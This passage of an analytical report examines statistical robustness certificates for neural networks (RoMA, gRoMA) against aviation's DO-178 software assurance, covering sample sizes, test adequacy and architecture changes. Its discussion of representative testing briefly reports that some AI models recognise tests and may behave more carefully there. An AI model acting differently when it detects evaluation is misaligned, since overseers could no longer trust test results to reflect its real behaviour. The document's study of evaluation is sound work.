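| Glare | 10% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
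| Scratched lens | 1% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Total | | | 10⁻⁹ |

The total includes only the listed disturbances. Levy and Perl call the example a proof of concept and report no measurements from it.

### Checks on the certificate

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) provides the main check on RoMA's accuracy. It compares RoMA's estimates with exact failure rates, calculated by an algorithm that divides up the whole input space. The exact algorithm finished on six small artificial networks.

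| Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate |
|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% |
| 20.88% | 20.76% |
| 50.33% | 50.48% |
| 55.44% | 54.44% |
| 68.20% | 67.94% |
| 95.35% | 95.41% |

The estimates are close, but four of the six are too low, which is the dangerous direction. An error of one percentage point is ten million times as large as a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. The exact algorithm ran out of time on all five ACAS Xu networks, so nobody knows how accurate RoMA's figures for them are, although Levy and Perl's summary gives the impression that the check included such networks.

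Levy and colleagues also tried RoMA on two versions of the language model BERT. When they added typing errors to the text, the confidence values did not follow a normal distribution even after the transformation. The estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact figures, but the method offers no formal guarantee without a normal distribution.

A failure limit of 10⁻⁹ would require an enormous sample. Levy and Perl say that Hoeffding's inequality lets developers calculate the sample size in advance, but do not give the result. To estimate a failure rate to within 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, the number of samples must be at least

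ln(200) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁸.

This would take about 84,000 years at a million samples a second. By comparison, *gRoMA* (2023) reports a trial with 100 images per category and an error tolerance of 5%.

A developer could do much better by counting failures directly. If there were none, about 4.6 billion samples would be enough for the same confidence. Testing them would take 77 minutes at the same speed, and the method does not assume a normal distribution. But the samples would have to be independent examples of what the system will meet in use. A computer can easily make billions of altered copies of a few thousand photographs, but these would not be independent, because they would show the same pedestrians as the originals.

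The score also leaves out some failures, because gRoMA alters only images that the network already classifies correctly. In the published trial, the network's accuracy was 93.7%, but its robustness scores ranged from 99.52% to 99.91%. If an emergency brake failed to recognise a pedestrian in a clear photograph, the failure would not lower its score. Levy and Perl also compare a probability per altered image with a limit per hour of driving, although a camera taking ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour.

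Levy and Perl acknowledge several other limits. The certificate does not apply to inputs outside the chosen domain, and the authority may choose the domain badly. As *RoMA* (2021) explains, the method assumes that failures come from random disturbances, not from an attacker. Levy and Perl also warn that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, "falsely certifying an unsafe system". Aviation looks for unintended functions because of the same danger.

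### What the certificate takes from aviation

Levy and Perl present their proposal as an application of aviation's approach. They borrow its 10⁻⁹ figure and cite the safety record of software developed under DO-178. They also write that their procedure "replaces structural inspection" with sampling. But developers achieved that safety record with requirements tracing, reviews and coverage analysis as well as tests, and DO-178C explicitly excludes guidance on using software reliability models. The precedent therefore supports setting a numerical target for the whole aircraft system, but not using sampling to show that software meets it.

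They have a fair reason for leaving out the structural half, since nobody can read a large network's weights as an engineer reads code. But a sampling test does not replace structural coverage. Suppose an authority set the braking program's failure limit at 10⁻⁹ per reading, with all sensor readings equally likely. The faulty program releases the brake at one reading in 4.3 billion, a failure rate of about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so it would qualify for certification. If the authority limited the domain to distances of 50 metres or less, the rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the same program would not qualify. An engineer who saw the gap in the coverage report would remove the leftover lines in either case.

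If a regulator requires only a less demanding limit, such as one failure in 100 demands, a feasible number of representative tests can provide assurance that does not depend on how developers built the system. The regulator can then treat systems with the same test record alike.

However, whether the tests are representative can depend on the system. A set of simulated road scenes may represent ordinary driving well for a car that treats simulated and real scenes alike, but it would be misleading for a car that recognises the simulator and drives more carefully there. Some AI models recognise tests, so two models with the same score may need different amounts of further evidence. The DeepMind reviewers describe a similar ambiguity. A model that does not take advantage of its situation during a test may not understand the situation, or may understand it and choose not to act.

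The argument from aviation therefore defeats implementation-independent assurance for general-purpose models in high-stakes uses, where the required failure rates are too low to confirm by sampling and nobody can list all the relevant conditions. It does not defeat such assurance for narrow systems that testers can check exhaustively, or for uses that can tolerate a failure rate high enough to measure by sampling.

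### What would survive a change of architecture

If developers replaced today's neural networks with something else, evaluators could keep some of their work and would have to redo the rest.

| Part of an evaluation | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and forbidden outcomes | Yes | They describe what people need from the system |
| Acceptable failure rates | Yes, if the system has the same role | They depend on the harm a failure would do |
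| Test scenarios and correct answers | Mostly | Some target the weaknesses of one design |
| Scores | No | They describe the system that was in front of the testers |
| Measure of whether the testing was adequate | No | It depends on what the system is made of |

Faults in a specification carry over into the programs written from it. Ron and colleagues trace many of the failures shared by their AI-written programs to difficult or ambiguous parts of the old specification.

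Test scenarios may need work before they are portable. In an earlier experiment with the anti-missile specification, correct programs had sometimes disagreed because they rounded numbers in a different order. Knight and Leveson therefore gave every student the same function for comparing numbers. Ron and colleagues supplied a similar function. They also wrote a new reference program in Python to determine the right answers, and checked that program with 82 tests of its own.

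Other scenarios become less useful because they target a particular design. Levy and colleagues suggest that typing errors may disrupt language models by changing how they divide words into tokens. A model that read text one letter at a time might lack this weakness but have others that nobody had thought to test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that black-box methods perform well in practice but do not reveal why a safeguard failed. Without knowing the cause, an evaluator cannot ask whether the new design shares it and can only rerun the old test, which may no longer reach the weak point.

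The DeepMind reviewers warn that results for one version of a model guarantee nothing about the next unless the developer controls changes and repeats the relevant tests. In Levy and Perl's procedure, the developer also retests an updated system against the same δ and ε.

Aviation has detailed rules on when earlier evidence remains valid. Zietsman describes the rules in DO-330, the guidance on approving software tools that engineers use during certification. If the tool and its environment are unchanged, the approval remains valid. If only the environment has changed, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must analyse the effects of the change and renew the affected parts of the approval. A new AI architecture would probably affect most of the approval.

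The measure of adequacy is the hardest part to replace. A tester can tell whether a system passed a test from the specification and the output alone, but has to know something about the system as well to tell whether there were enough tests, as the clean and faulty versions of the braking program show.

Counting the tests is a poor substitute, because several tests can check the same thing. DeepMind's safety case included 11 tests of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances and its ability to use that knowledge. The reviewers found that nine checked essentially the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task, and they put the number of distinct tests at about three.

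Aviation is now going through its own change of architecture. It has kept its failure categories and software levels, and still expects developers to test against requirements. Zietsman reports that, for machine learning, the planned standard ED-324 replaces code tracing with a record of where the data and the model came from. Neither the FAA nor EASA has adopted a counterpart to structural coverage for the neural network itself.
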